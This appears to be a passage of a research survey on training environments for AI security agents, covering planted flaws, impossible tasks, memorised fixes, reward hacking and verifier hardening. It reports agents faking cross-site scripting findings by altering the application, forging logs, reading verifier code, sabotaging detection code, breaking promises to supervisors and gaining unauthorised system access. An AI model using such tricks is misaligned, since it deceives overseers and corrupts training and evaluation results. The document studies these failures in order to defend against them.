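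These results are good evidence that planted flaws are useful for training. Lbath and colleagues did not compare planted flaws with an equal number of real ones, so the results don't show whether the planted flaws are as useful.

### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

Lbath and colleagues did compare the planted changes with the patches for 300 real flaws in SEC-bench. For each measure, such as the number of functions changed, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

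D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of planted changes with a value of at most x and G(x) is the same share for real patches. For example, if 80 percent of planted changes and 60 percent of real patches touched only one function, D would be at least 0.20. Identical distributions have a distance of 0.

No fixed value of D counts as close enough, so the researchers also measured the distance between two groups of real SEC-bench patches, one of 200 and the other of 100.

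| Measure | Planted changes and real patches | Two groups of real patches |
|---|---|---|
| Functions changed | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Files changed | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Separate blocks of changed lines | 0.243 | 0.205 |

The main part of the paper reports only the first row and concludes that the planted flaws are "near-realistic". The other two rows, from the appendix, are evidence against this conclusion. Lbath and colleagues also measured the numbers of changed and added lines but did not report distances for them.

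The comparison is also a lenient test of the planted flaws, because small groups differ more by chance. For groups of 200 and 100, chance could produce a distance of up to about 0.17 at the usual 5 percent level. For 1,034 planted changes and 300 real patches, the limit is about 0.09, and all three distances exceed it. The planted changes therefore differ measurably, though moderately, from real patches.

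More importantly, these measures cover only the size and spread of a change, not how hard the flaw is to find or how much damage it could do. The median planted change affects two lines, and 1,025 of the 1,034 changes are in a single file. The mix of flaws is also narrow. Although it covers 63 categories, four kinds of memory and counting error make up 57 percent of the set, and incorrect authorisation, where a program lets the wrong person do something, appears only twice.

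A model trained on this set would get plenty of practice at restoring a missing check but very little at redesigning a faulty set of permissions. Rebuilt flaws are better for teaching the second skill, though they take more time and money to produce.

### When an impossible task looks like a weak model

If a model fails a task sixteen times, the recorded rewards are the same whether the model lacks the skill or the task is impossible.

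In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how common impossible tasks can be. They had a language model generate 500 websites, such as shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks. They found a sequence of actions that reached the goal for only 48.6 percent of the tasks. The search was limited to sequences of a certain length, so it may have missed some long solutions, but people also completed only 36.9 percent of the tasks.

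Individual pages looked plausible, but the websites did not work as a whole. Some links led nowhere, prices differed between pages, and buttons that a task required were missing. Simple rules for finding broken links and invalid data raised the share of tasks that could be completed to only 53.2 percent. A fuller process that also used language models to find and repair faults raised it to 94.8 percent, and people then completed 91.4 percent of the tasks.

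On the original websites, a perfect model would have scored about 49 percent. A model that could do 60 percent of the tasks that were possible would have scored about 29 percent, and its developers might have concluded that it needed more training.

The effect of impossible tasks on training depends on the algorithm. Under GRPO, they only waste computing power. Zhang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt with a learned estimate of how well it should have gone. If that estimate comes mostly from working websites, a failed attempt on a broken one scores below it, as if the model had made a mistake, and training discourages correct steps.

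GRPO has a similar problem when an environment fails only some of the time. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are correct, but the server crashes during two of those 8 and they are scored 0. The mean reward is 6/16, or 0.375, so those two attempts each receive an advantage of −0.375, the same as the real failures. An impossible task with a weak verifier is worse, because only attempts that cheat can earn the reward.

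Zhang and colleagues also removed their check for impossible tasks. The share of possible tasks fell from 94.8 to 75.6 percent, and the trained model's success rate on new websites fell from 58.7 to 38.5 percent. This is strong evidence that validity matters, although the tasks were ordinary web tasks and the model was very small.

Other generators have had fewer failures. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 8 of 144 sampled tasks were invalid. Its system wrote tasks for existing environments, while Zhang and colleagues also generated the websites, which probably explains much of the difference. *X-Coder* (2026) found wrong reference solutions in 12.7 percent of 150 generated programming tasks. A similar share had wrong expected test results, but nearly all of those came from one fault that a simple filter could remove.

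Strict filtering discards many tasks. In one pass over 15,000 generated terminal tasks, *T1* (2026) accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and marked the rest as borderline. Loosening the filter to keep more tasks can make the trained model worse. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), removing one validity check increased the number of tasks from 3,000 to 3,252, but 9.9 percent of the larger set was invalid and the model trained on it performed worse.

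### Telling the two apart

A passing reference solution is the best evidence that a task is possible, so CVE-Factory runs its fix before accepting a task. Without a reference solution, developers often check whether a strong model can solve the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports discarding every task that such a model did not solve within a fixed number of attempts, but acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible.

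This rule also removes some of the hardest valid tasks. If the strong model solves a task 10 percent of the time, it will fail all eight independent attempts about 43 percent of the time. Such tasks may be the most useful for training a model that is already strong.

*MiMo-V2.6* uses a more informative check for its coding tasks. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts and judges whether each solution is correct. If the second agent considers a solution correct but it failed the tests, the tests may be too strict or the environment may have malfunctioned. If it considers a passing solution wrong, the tests may be too weak. People or agents can then look at the evidence for that task instead of discarding the task for a low pass rate.

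Recording why an attempt failed also helps. *ScienceIDE* (2026) excludes attempts in which the verifier crashed, the machine ran out of memory or a reference file was missing, but it counts running out of time as a failure by the model. This is reasonable if the time limit is fair, but a slow environment could make a capable model look weak.

### Remembered answers

A valid task can still teach little if the model read the published fix during its original training. When the model recalls the fix in only some attempts, training rewards recall instead of the ability to find a repair.

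The simplest control is to use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. Ullah and colleagues used only such flaws, 841 in all, in their main test of CVE-Genie, so its models' training data could not have described them. A newer model's training data may describe all of them, so trainers need recent disclosures for each new model, and those are the scarcest.

LiveCVEBench is updated for this reason. Luo and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws published before and after the model's release, and nearly all the models did worse on the later ones. When the researchers examined the attempts, they found that the main cause was the models' greater familiarity with the older projects, where they found the relevant code sooner, rather than memorised fixes. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on older flaws and 10.3 steps on newer ones.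 The kinds of flaw had also changed, so the drop in scores isn't a direct measure of memorisation.

Randomly generated secrets, like the flags in Random-Crypto, prevent a model from reciting an old answer, but they don't help with repair tasks, where the answer is a piece of code. Planted flaws work better there because nobody has published a fix for them. But the correct repair restores the original code, which is public. CyberForge's projects include widely used software such as the image library libpng, and a model may remember parts of it.

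Lbath and colleagues blocked network access and withheld the reference patch while the teachers worked. These precautions stop a model from looking up the answer but not from remembering it. Network restrictions also need checking, since *ScienceIDE* reports 13 attempts that were scored as solved after the model had fetched material online, even though its environment was supposed to be isolated.

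Memorization could also have affected the SEC-bench results. The benchmark appeared in 2025 and Gemma 4 in 2026, so Gemma 4's original training data may include some of the published fixes. The model had the same advantage before the further training, so memorization alone cannot explain the rise from 58.0 to 72.7 percent. But the further training could have made the model better at using memorized fixes. A test on flaws disclosed after Gemma 4's original training data ends would help show whether this contributed to the rise.

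## Passing the check without doing the task

A model that has memorized a published fix still produces a working repair. Reward hacking is worse because the model gets the reward without doing the intended task.

### What counts as reward hacking

Specification gaming is an older name for much the same thing. Anthropic describes it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. It would include a model that properly repairs a bug in a different function from the one the task's author expected, and that model has not cheated, because it accomplished the task.

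Honest mistakes and random verifier errors can also look like reward hacking. The table uses the earlier example of the web server that crashes on oversized requests. The verifier sends one such request and checks that the server is still running.

| What happened | Task done? | Verdict | Would the same approach pass again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the model sets the size limit too high | No | Failure | No |
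| Random error: the repair is wrong, but the test request gets lost on the way | No | Success | Only by luck |
| Reward hacking: the model makes the server refuse every request | No | Success | Yes |
| Unforeseen solution: the model repairs a different part of the code | Yes | Success, or a false reject | Yes |

The last column separates reward hacking from random error. Egashira and colleagues showed experimentally that errors a model can repeat do far more harm in training than random ones.

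This definition ignores intention. A model may refuse every request because it has noticed that the test is weak, or because it thinks refusal is a sensible defence. The finished code may be identical in the two cases, and the verifier gives both the same reward. Intention matters more for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

### An agent that faked security flaws

*RECEIPT*, from the University of California, Berkeley, documents reward hacking in a security task. The task was to find cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser without controlling the server or that user's computer. For example, an attacker could post a comment containing a script on a vulnerable forum, and the forum would send the script to everyone who opened the page.

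The researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, search open-source web applications for such flaws, with a limit of $20 and five hours per application. The agent could read the source code, run commands on the server, control a browser and log in to all the test accounts, including administrators' accounts. This access was useful, as three conventional scanners that tested only from the outside found no real flaws in 50 applications. But the access also gave the agent ways to fake a result.

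An obvious verifier watches a browser and accepts a report if the script runs there. The agent satisfied this kind of verifier without a real flaw in three ways:

- **Changing the application from inside.** The agent used its access to the server to put a script into the stored data or to alter the source code. It could therefore plant a flaw and then report finding it.
- **Running the script in the browser directly.** The agent's own test code controlled the browser that the verifier was watching, so the script could run without ever passing through the application.
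- **Using the wrong accounts.** Some applications deliberately let administrators add scripts to pages, so a script from an administrator is a feature working as designed. A script that runs only in the attacker's own browser is not a valid flaw either.

The researchers set three requirements for a verifier. The script must really run in a browser, the agent must not be able to tamper with the evidence, and a realistic attacker must be able to carry out the attack against somebody else. Changing the application or running the script directly breaks the second requirement, and using the wrong accounts breaks the third. All three methods still run a script in a browser, so a verifier that checks only for that will accept them.

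When the agent judged its own work, it often reported success after seeing the text of its script in a page the server returned, although no browser had run the script. This looks more like an honest mistake than reward hacking, because the agent misread weak evidence and had no separate verifier to satisfy.

### Why the first automatic check made the reports worse

The researchers built their verifier up in four steps:

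1. A browser check replaces the agent's own judgment. The verifier creates a new random token each time and accepts a report only if a script in the victim's browser returns that token.
2. Isolation restores a fresh copy of the application before each check, which removes any changes the agent made during its search.
3. Limits on the submission restrict what each side can do. The attacker's part may be any program, but it can reach the application only over the web. The victim's part may contain only ordinary actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling.
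4. Separated roles give the attacker's program only the attacker's account. More powerful accounts get new passwords that the agent has never seen.

They then ran the same agent on 27 applications with each version of the verifier. The table gives the results. Precision is the share of reports that were real flaws.

| Verifier | Reports | Real flaws | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
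| Agent judges itself | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Browser check | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| With isolation | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
| With limits on the submission | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| With separated roles | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

The first automatic check, run in a browser, lowered precision from 45 to 9 percent. When the agent judged its own work, it often decided early that it had found a flaw and stopped. The browser check rejected that weak evidence, so the agent kept trying and often found that it could pass by changing the database or files. It also found twice as many real flaws, but a person would have had to pick those 10 out of 111 reports.

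If a trainer had used this browser check as the reward, 91 percent of the rewards would have gone to false reports. An objective test of a real event can therefore be a worse source of reward than the model opinion it is meant to replace. Precision returned nearly to its original level only after the verifier had two more protections.

The fourth step blocks cheating without blocking unexpected attacks. RECEIPT restricts only the powers that the attacker starts with, whereas a simpler rule would reject any attack that uses an administrator's powers. If the attacker's program gains administrator access through a genuine flaw while the verifier is replaying the attack, the program may use that access, and the attack counts.

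The verifier also accepts flaws other than the intended one. In six of 45 tested applications with known cross-site scripting flaws, the agent found a different real flaw but not the known one.

The 100 percent in the last row rests on only 14 reports. All 30 reports on the larger set of 50 applications were real, but that result is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10 percent. The researchers confirmed the reports by hand, using the same definition of a valid attack built into the verifier. If they assigned the roles wrongly for some application, for instance by treating a trusted author as an attacker, the verifier and the manual check could be wrong in the same way.

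They also tested only one agent with one model. Each row of the table comes from a new search by the agent, not from filtering the same list of reports more strictly. That explains how the number of real flaws could rise as the rules became stricter, although a difference as small as 13 versus 14 could easily be chance.

Most importantly, the agent was searching for a submission that passed, and its parameters never changed. It received the verifier's result after each attempt and tried again. The experiment shows that a capable model can find the gaps in a verifier within a few hours, without being trained to do so on that verifier. It doesn't show how weeks of training on such rewards would affect a model.

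### How training spreads a successful trick

Models do cheat during training. Hu and colleagues note that developers report reward hacking in the documents they publish with recent leading models. The problem may be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

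A model that cheats after training may have cheated before it, so researchers have to compare the model before and after. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by recording the reward alongside a separate, more reliable measure of correctness. In the cases where reinforcement learning raised the reward above the starting model's, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong was even higher than in the whole set. Training had therefore reinforced cheating rather than just failing to remove it.

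The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a simple equation for how fast such behaviour spreads under GRPO, borrowing from population genetics. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour. Let g be its advantage, meaning how far its average reward exceeds that of other attempts, in standard deviations of the group's rewards. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), then change at the rate

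dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

The equation follows from the way GRPO compares attempts. Attempts with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − π), and the others have −gπ. Each kind of attempt gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage, so the behaviour gains κη g π(1 − π) and the alternatives lose the same amount. The difference between these two changes is the right-hand side of the equation.

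In terms of shares rather than log-odds, this becomes dπ/dt ≈ 2κη g π²(1 − π)². Rad and colleagues derived the same equation for training with a faulty verifier, except that theirs has J/σ in place of g and a different constant. In both cases, rare behaviour spreads slowly because the model seldom produces it and so is seldom rewarded for it. The next table shows how long a trick would take to reach half of all attempts if g stayed constant.

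| Share of attempts at the start | Time to reach 50%, in units of 1/(2κηg) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |

A trick that starts ten times rarer takes roughly eight or nine times as long to become dominant. A short training run may therefore end before a rare trick becomes noticeable, and a longer run in the same environments could produce very different behavior.

The pressure towards cheating is stronger on difficult tasks. Suppose a tenth of the attempts cheat, and cheating passes 90 percent of the time. If honest attempts pass 80 percent of the time, g is about 0.25. If they pass 5 percent of the time, g is about 2.5, so the pressure is ten times as strong. Many security tasks are this difficult, at least early in training.

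These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast, because the Beam developers fitted the learning constant to a single run and g will usually change as the model improves. However, they predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward.

Ordinary performance tests may not reveal that a trick has spread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which models often learned to exploit loopholes deliberately placed in their environments. Meanwhile, their scores on standard measures sometimes held steady or improved. The tricks transferred to other tasks in limited ways. Student models also learned the tricks by imitating a capable teacher, although in several cases the tricks persisted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement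 learning.

The transfer from teacher to student matters for security because many security training sets consist of a stronger model's successful attempts. If a weak verifier selected those attempts, a student could learn to cheat without ever training against that verifier.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that learning to cheat on coding tests can lead to emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in which the model was trained.

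The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in further training documents or in a prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to deceive and sabotage, although they never trained it to do either.

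When asked about its goals, the model reasoned in half of its answers about pretending to have better goals than it had. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. It also cooperated with fictional attackers. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

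One remedy the researchers tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but the broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns more generally to ignore what people want, while a model that has permission to cheat learns only how to pass the tests.

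The model's intention, or something that works like it, matters here. By the same reasoning, a model that passes a patch verifier with a shallow fix it believes is correct should be less likely to misbehave on other tasks than one that knowingly edits the test. This is only an inference, because MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test honest errors of this kind.

The permission may also have to come during the task. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to give it in advance by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the way to earn a reward. A control group trained in a version of the environment without the loopholes. The documents didn't protect against the broader misconduct. The experiment was small, with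 24 training steps and four runs for each condition that used documents, but it suggests that a general belief that cheating is fine doesn't work as well as explicit permission during the task.

The results of MacDiarmid and colleagues are strong evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can cause misconduct elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and selected environments where cheating worked, so it probably cheated far more than it would have if they had been trying to prevent it. Some of the tests also used obviously artificial situations.

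In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault resembles what a model might learn from a carelessly designed reward, but the resemblance doesn't establish that such a reward caused the incidents.

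Some experimental evidence supports a link between reward hacking and autonomous cyberattacks. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reported on an Anthropic study of a model trained to pursue reward, which Hu and colleagues cite as a sign that reward hacking could lead to such attacks. But in its later assessment of the real incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The study shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't establish what caused those incidents.

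### Behaviour that depends on what earns a reward

A model can also pursue reward without cheating. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that base their behaviour on what they believe the verifier rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. In their definition, the verifier may be a program, a learned reward model or a monitor that watches a model in use.

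Neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about rewards. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it thinks good behaviour earns the reward. When the verifier rewards what the developers want, such a model looks exactly like one that shares their aims.

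To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the verifier. They trained two copies of each model on artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set of documents stated that the verifier preferred one way of writing a loop in Python and that the developer's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

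gap = (rate of style f when the verifier prefers f and the developer does not) − (rate of style f when the developer prefers f and the verifier does not).

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent. The gap is 50 points in the verifier's favour. If the documents had only made the style more familiar, both copies would use it more often and the gap would be near zero. If the model followed the developer instead of the verifier, the gap would be negative.

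The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a model may not believe a statement in its prompt, or may recognise the statement as a test. In one example, a model wrote that it should follow the user's preference because the people testing it would reward that.

They checked the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one to please the verifier and one to please the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it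 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The main experiment applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

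| Version of o3 | Documents say the verifier rewards completing the task | Documents say the verifier rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on believing that honesty earned the reward. When it believed this, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. Before training on any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as in the 87 percent condition, so it may already have assumed that completing the task was what counted.

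Across 14 coding tests, the gap between the verifier and other parties also tended to grow during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and the developer. These comparisons are an important control, because if later versions had just learned more from documents, their behaviour should have shifted here too.

Højmark and colleagues measured how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the reward. They did so in one run, on versions of a model that had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The experiment provides little evidence about how the released o3 behaves. The researchers also did not compare a run with weak verifiers to one with strong verifiers, so the experiment can't show that faulty verifiers caused the trend.

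In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tested for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, and the two training runs may have differed greatly in length and type of task. The result doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every model trained with verifiers becomes a reward-seeker.

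If the o3 result holds more widely, better verifiers would solve only part of the problem. A perfect verifier would stop rewarding cheating, but a reward-seeking model would still earn full marks by doing the task properly. Training would therefore put no pressure on it to change, and its behaviour on tasks without a verifier would remain uncertain.

### Predictions about more varied training

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies train models for longer, because working out what the verifier rewards is useful in nearly every environment. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simplified mathematical model, which predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

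Suppose a company has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts, and each environment has its own trick for earning the reward. With 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts at learning each trick. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10. Reasoning about what the verifier will accept works in every environment, so the model gets 10,000 attempts at practising it in both cases. Greater variety therefore weakens the separate tricks but not the general strategy.

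In the simplified model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. These results come from equations, not from training a language model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has firmer support. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The tests support the framework as a description of training, but they do not yet measure reward-seeking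 in a large commercial run.

The prediction is a problem for OpenAI's argument that the varied tasks in IH-Challenge teach a model to follow the more trusted instruction. Trying to satisfy the verifier is also a general strategy and would work equally well on those tasks, so their variety rules out narrow habits but doesn't determine which of the two strategies the model learns. Both earn the same reward when every verdict is correct, but trying to satisfy the verifier earns more when some verifiers have gaps that a model can predict.

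## Strengthening weak verifiers

Trainers can reduce reward hacking by finding and closing gaps in their verifiers before a model learns to exploit them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI models can do this automatically.

### How common weak verifiers are

The researchers first audited 1,860 tasks from five public collections in which an agent works in a Linux terminal. They told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the work, and did not show them the verifier's code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a judging model classified 3,632, or 75 percent, as cheating. These came from 409 tasks, 22 percent of those audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of AI agents, 47 of the 89 tasks were open to cheating.

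Two earlier papers count fewer environments where a model can cheat, based on what appear to be the same cheating attempts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331, including 14 in Terminal Bench 2.0, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323, including 13. All three papers report 3,632 cheating attempts by the same three models, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted environments. Roughly one in six is a safer estimate than 22 percent, and the figure for Terminal Bench 2.0 is very uncertain. These counts cover environments where a model can cheat when told to and don't measure how often it would cheat unprompted.

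Bercovich and colleagues sorted the cheating attempts by type, and some attempts fit more than one type. In 2,243 attempts, the model wrote a program that passed the tests without doing any of the real work. In 1,071 it made up the expected output, and in 529 it read the verifier's code or the answers. In 80 attempts, the model weakened a system's security while reporting that it had followed the instructions.

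### What carries over to security

Most of the audited tasks involved general computing, such as configuring a service or training a model, so the 22 percent is not an estimate for security tasks. The figure for security tasks could differ because, for example, a long random flag is harder to fake than a log entry.

The types of weakness carry over to security tasks better than the percentage does. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reviewed known cases of cheating on agent benchmarks and identified eight types of weakness. The table pairs each with a way it could arise in a security task.

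| Type of weakness | Possible form in a security task |
|---|---|
| The model and the verifier share an environment | The model alters the application that it is supposed to attack |
| The answer is within reach | The container still holds the patch, the flag or a known PoV |
| The verifier runs code that the model controls | A submitted program interferes with the verifier |
| A judging model obeys text in the answer | A report talks the judge into accepting a false flaw |
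| The text matching is weak | The name of an error counts as proof that the error occurred |
| The check omits part of the task | The verifier tests a patch against only one PoV |
| The verifier trusts results that the model can influence | The test results come from the model's own container |
| The model has unnecessary permissions | Open network access lets the model download a published fix |

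Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing system in which a coding agent searches for these weaknesses. It got almost full marks on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. Another agent then patched the benchmarks, and nearly all of the original cheats stopped working. But BenchJack found new cheats when it audited the patched versions. The share of tasks open to cheating had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks.

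The patches tended to fail where the model and the verifier shared an environment. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone." Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10 percent on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them.

### Moving the verifier to a separate sandbox

Zeng and colleagues therefore change the design before they repair anything. The model works in one sandbox, and the verifier runs in another that starts from a clean copy of the environment. Only files on a fixed list are transferred from the model's sandbox to the verifier's. To make the list, their software runs the reference solution in a disposable container and records which files change. If a model replaces a system tool in its own sandbox, the verifier still uses the original, unless the list is too broad and includes that tool.

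Harbor (2026), which maintains a framework for running agent tasks, offers the same kind of separation but notes that the verifier can inspect only the copied files, not the processes running in the model's sandbox. This hardly affects tasks that produce a PoV or a patch, since both are files. It is a problem when success depends on the live state of a machine, such as whether a server is still running.

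The verifier can sometimes recreate that state by running the model's submission on a fresh target, as RECEIPT does when it replays an attack. But the verifier must then run code that the model wrote, which gives the model another opportunity to cheat.

### Attacking and repairing in turns

After separation, Zeng and colleagues run a loop with several AI agents:

1. An attacking agent receives the task, the verifier's code and the list of files. It has three attempts to pass without doing the work, and a judging model decides whether a passing attempt was a cheat.
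2. A repairing agent studies the cheat and changes the verifier, the environment or the list of files.
3. The repair must pass three acceptance tests. A reviewing model rejects it if it weakens a real check or changes what the task requires. Every stored good solution must still pass. Finally, a fresh solver that has only the original instruction must complete the task.
4. If the repair passes, the next attack targets the repaired version. Otherwise, the repairing agent learns why it failed and tries again.

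The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and usually stops early if the attacking agent finds no further cheat.

In one task, the model had to fix a program that shuts down its worker processes. The verifier relied on log entries, so the attacking agent forged them. The repaired verifier monitored the processes themselves, so the agent altered a worker and, in later rounds, substituted its own workers. After the fourth repair, the verifier ran the submitted program without permission to change the original workers, and the next three attacks failed.

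The fresh solver is useful because stored solutions cover only some of the correct approaches. In a task to build an image classifier, one repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver's program needed a file that was missing from the verifier's new list of files. The repairing agent added the file and kept its new checks against cheating.

### How much cheating remains

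Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-5.6-Luna and then tested the repaired environments with stronger models. This imitates a problem in training, where a model may become more capable than the models that checked its environments. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each column.

| State of the environment | Honest success | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, told of published tricks | Cheating, verifier's code in view |
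|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published tricks but made little difference when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code. The loop helped much more in that case, although cheating still worked in most attempts.

Showing the code to the weaker attacking agent during the loop was important. When the researchers withheld it from that agent, Opus 5's final success rate at cheating was 25.8 percent without hints and 91.2 percent with the code. Access to the code apparently made up for some of the difference in ability between the two models.

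The remaining cheats are concentrated in a few tasks. Without hints, Opus 5 cheated successfully in about 37 of 306 attempts, all on 18 tasks where it did so about two thirds of the time. A trainer who identified those tasks could remove them. If they stayed in the training set, they would regularly reward the model for cheating.

The column without hints is relevant because a model in training usually cannot see the verifier's code. The 63.1 percent matters too, because it shows how many weaknesses remain, and rewards can teach a model over thousands of attempts which shortcuts work.

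On difficult tasks, training could favour cheating even with the repaired verifier. The researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on, and Opus 5 solved more than 90 percent of them honestly. If a model instead solved a security task in only 5 percent of its honest attempts, and cheating worked 12.1 percent of the time, cheating would still earn reward more often than honest work.

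Results on two other collections also suggest caution:

- SETA consists of automatically generated terminal tasks, which resemble training data more closely. On 155 of these, the whole process reduced Opus 5's cheating from 90.1 to 35.1 percent without hints, and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent with the code in view.
- KernelBench asks for faster programs for graphics processors, and its verifier has to run each submitted program to time it. Cheating without hints fell from 93.1 percent to zero on 53 tasks, but cheating with the code in view fell only from 98.1 to 81.1 percent.

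KernelBench is probably the better guide to security tasks in which the verifier has to run a submitted patch or attack program.

The loop cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, not counting some calls to judging and reviewing models. Producing a planted flaw with CyberForge costs about $0.42, so strengthening a verifier could cost more than creating the task. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired environments, so the effect on reward hacking during training is unknown.

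### When a repair rejects honest work

A check that blocks a cheat may also reject an unusual but correct solution. Zeng and colleagues measured this by making repairs with and without the acceptance tests. They also compared the loop with a single repair based on up to 15 cheats collected in advance. The table again shows results for Opus 5.

| Repair method | Acceptance tests | Honest success | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, verifier's code in view |
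|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair | No | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Single repair | Yes | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Loop | No | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| Loop | Yes | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

With either method, skipping the acceptance tests blocked more cheats but also reduced honest success. Honest success fell more in the loop, where overly strict repairs could accumulate.

Suppose that 80 of 100 training attempts are honest and 20 are cheats. The original verifier would reward about 74 honest attempts and 14 cheats, so cheats would receive 16 percent of the rewards. After the loop with acceptance tests, the verifier would reward about 73 honest attempts and 2.4 cheats, or 3.2 percent. After the loop without those tests, it would reward 57 honest attempts and 1.5 cheats, or 2.6 percent. Omitting the tests would be a poor trade, because 16 fewer honest attempts would be rewarded in order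 to block roughly one more cheat.

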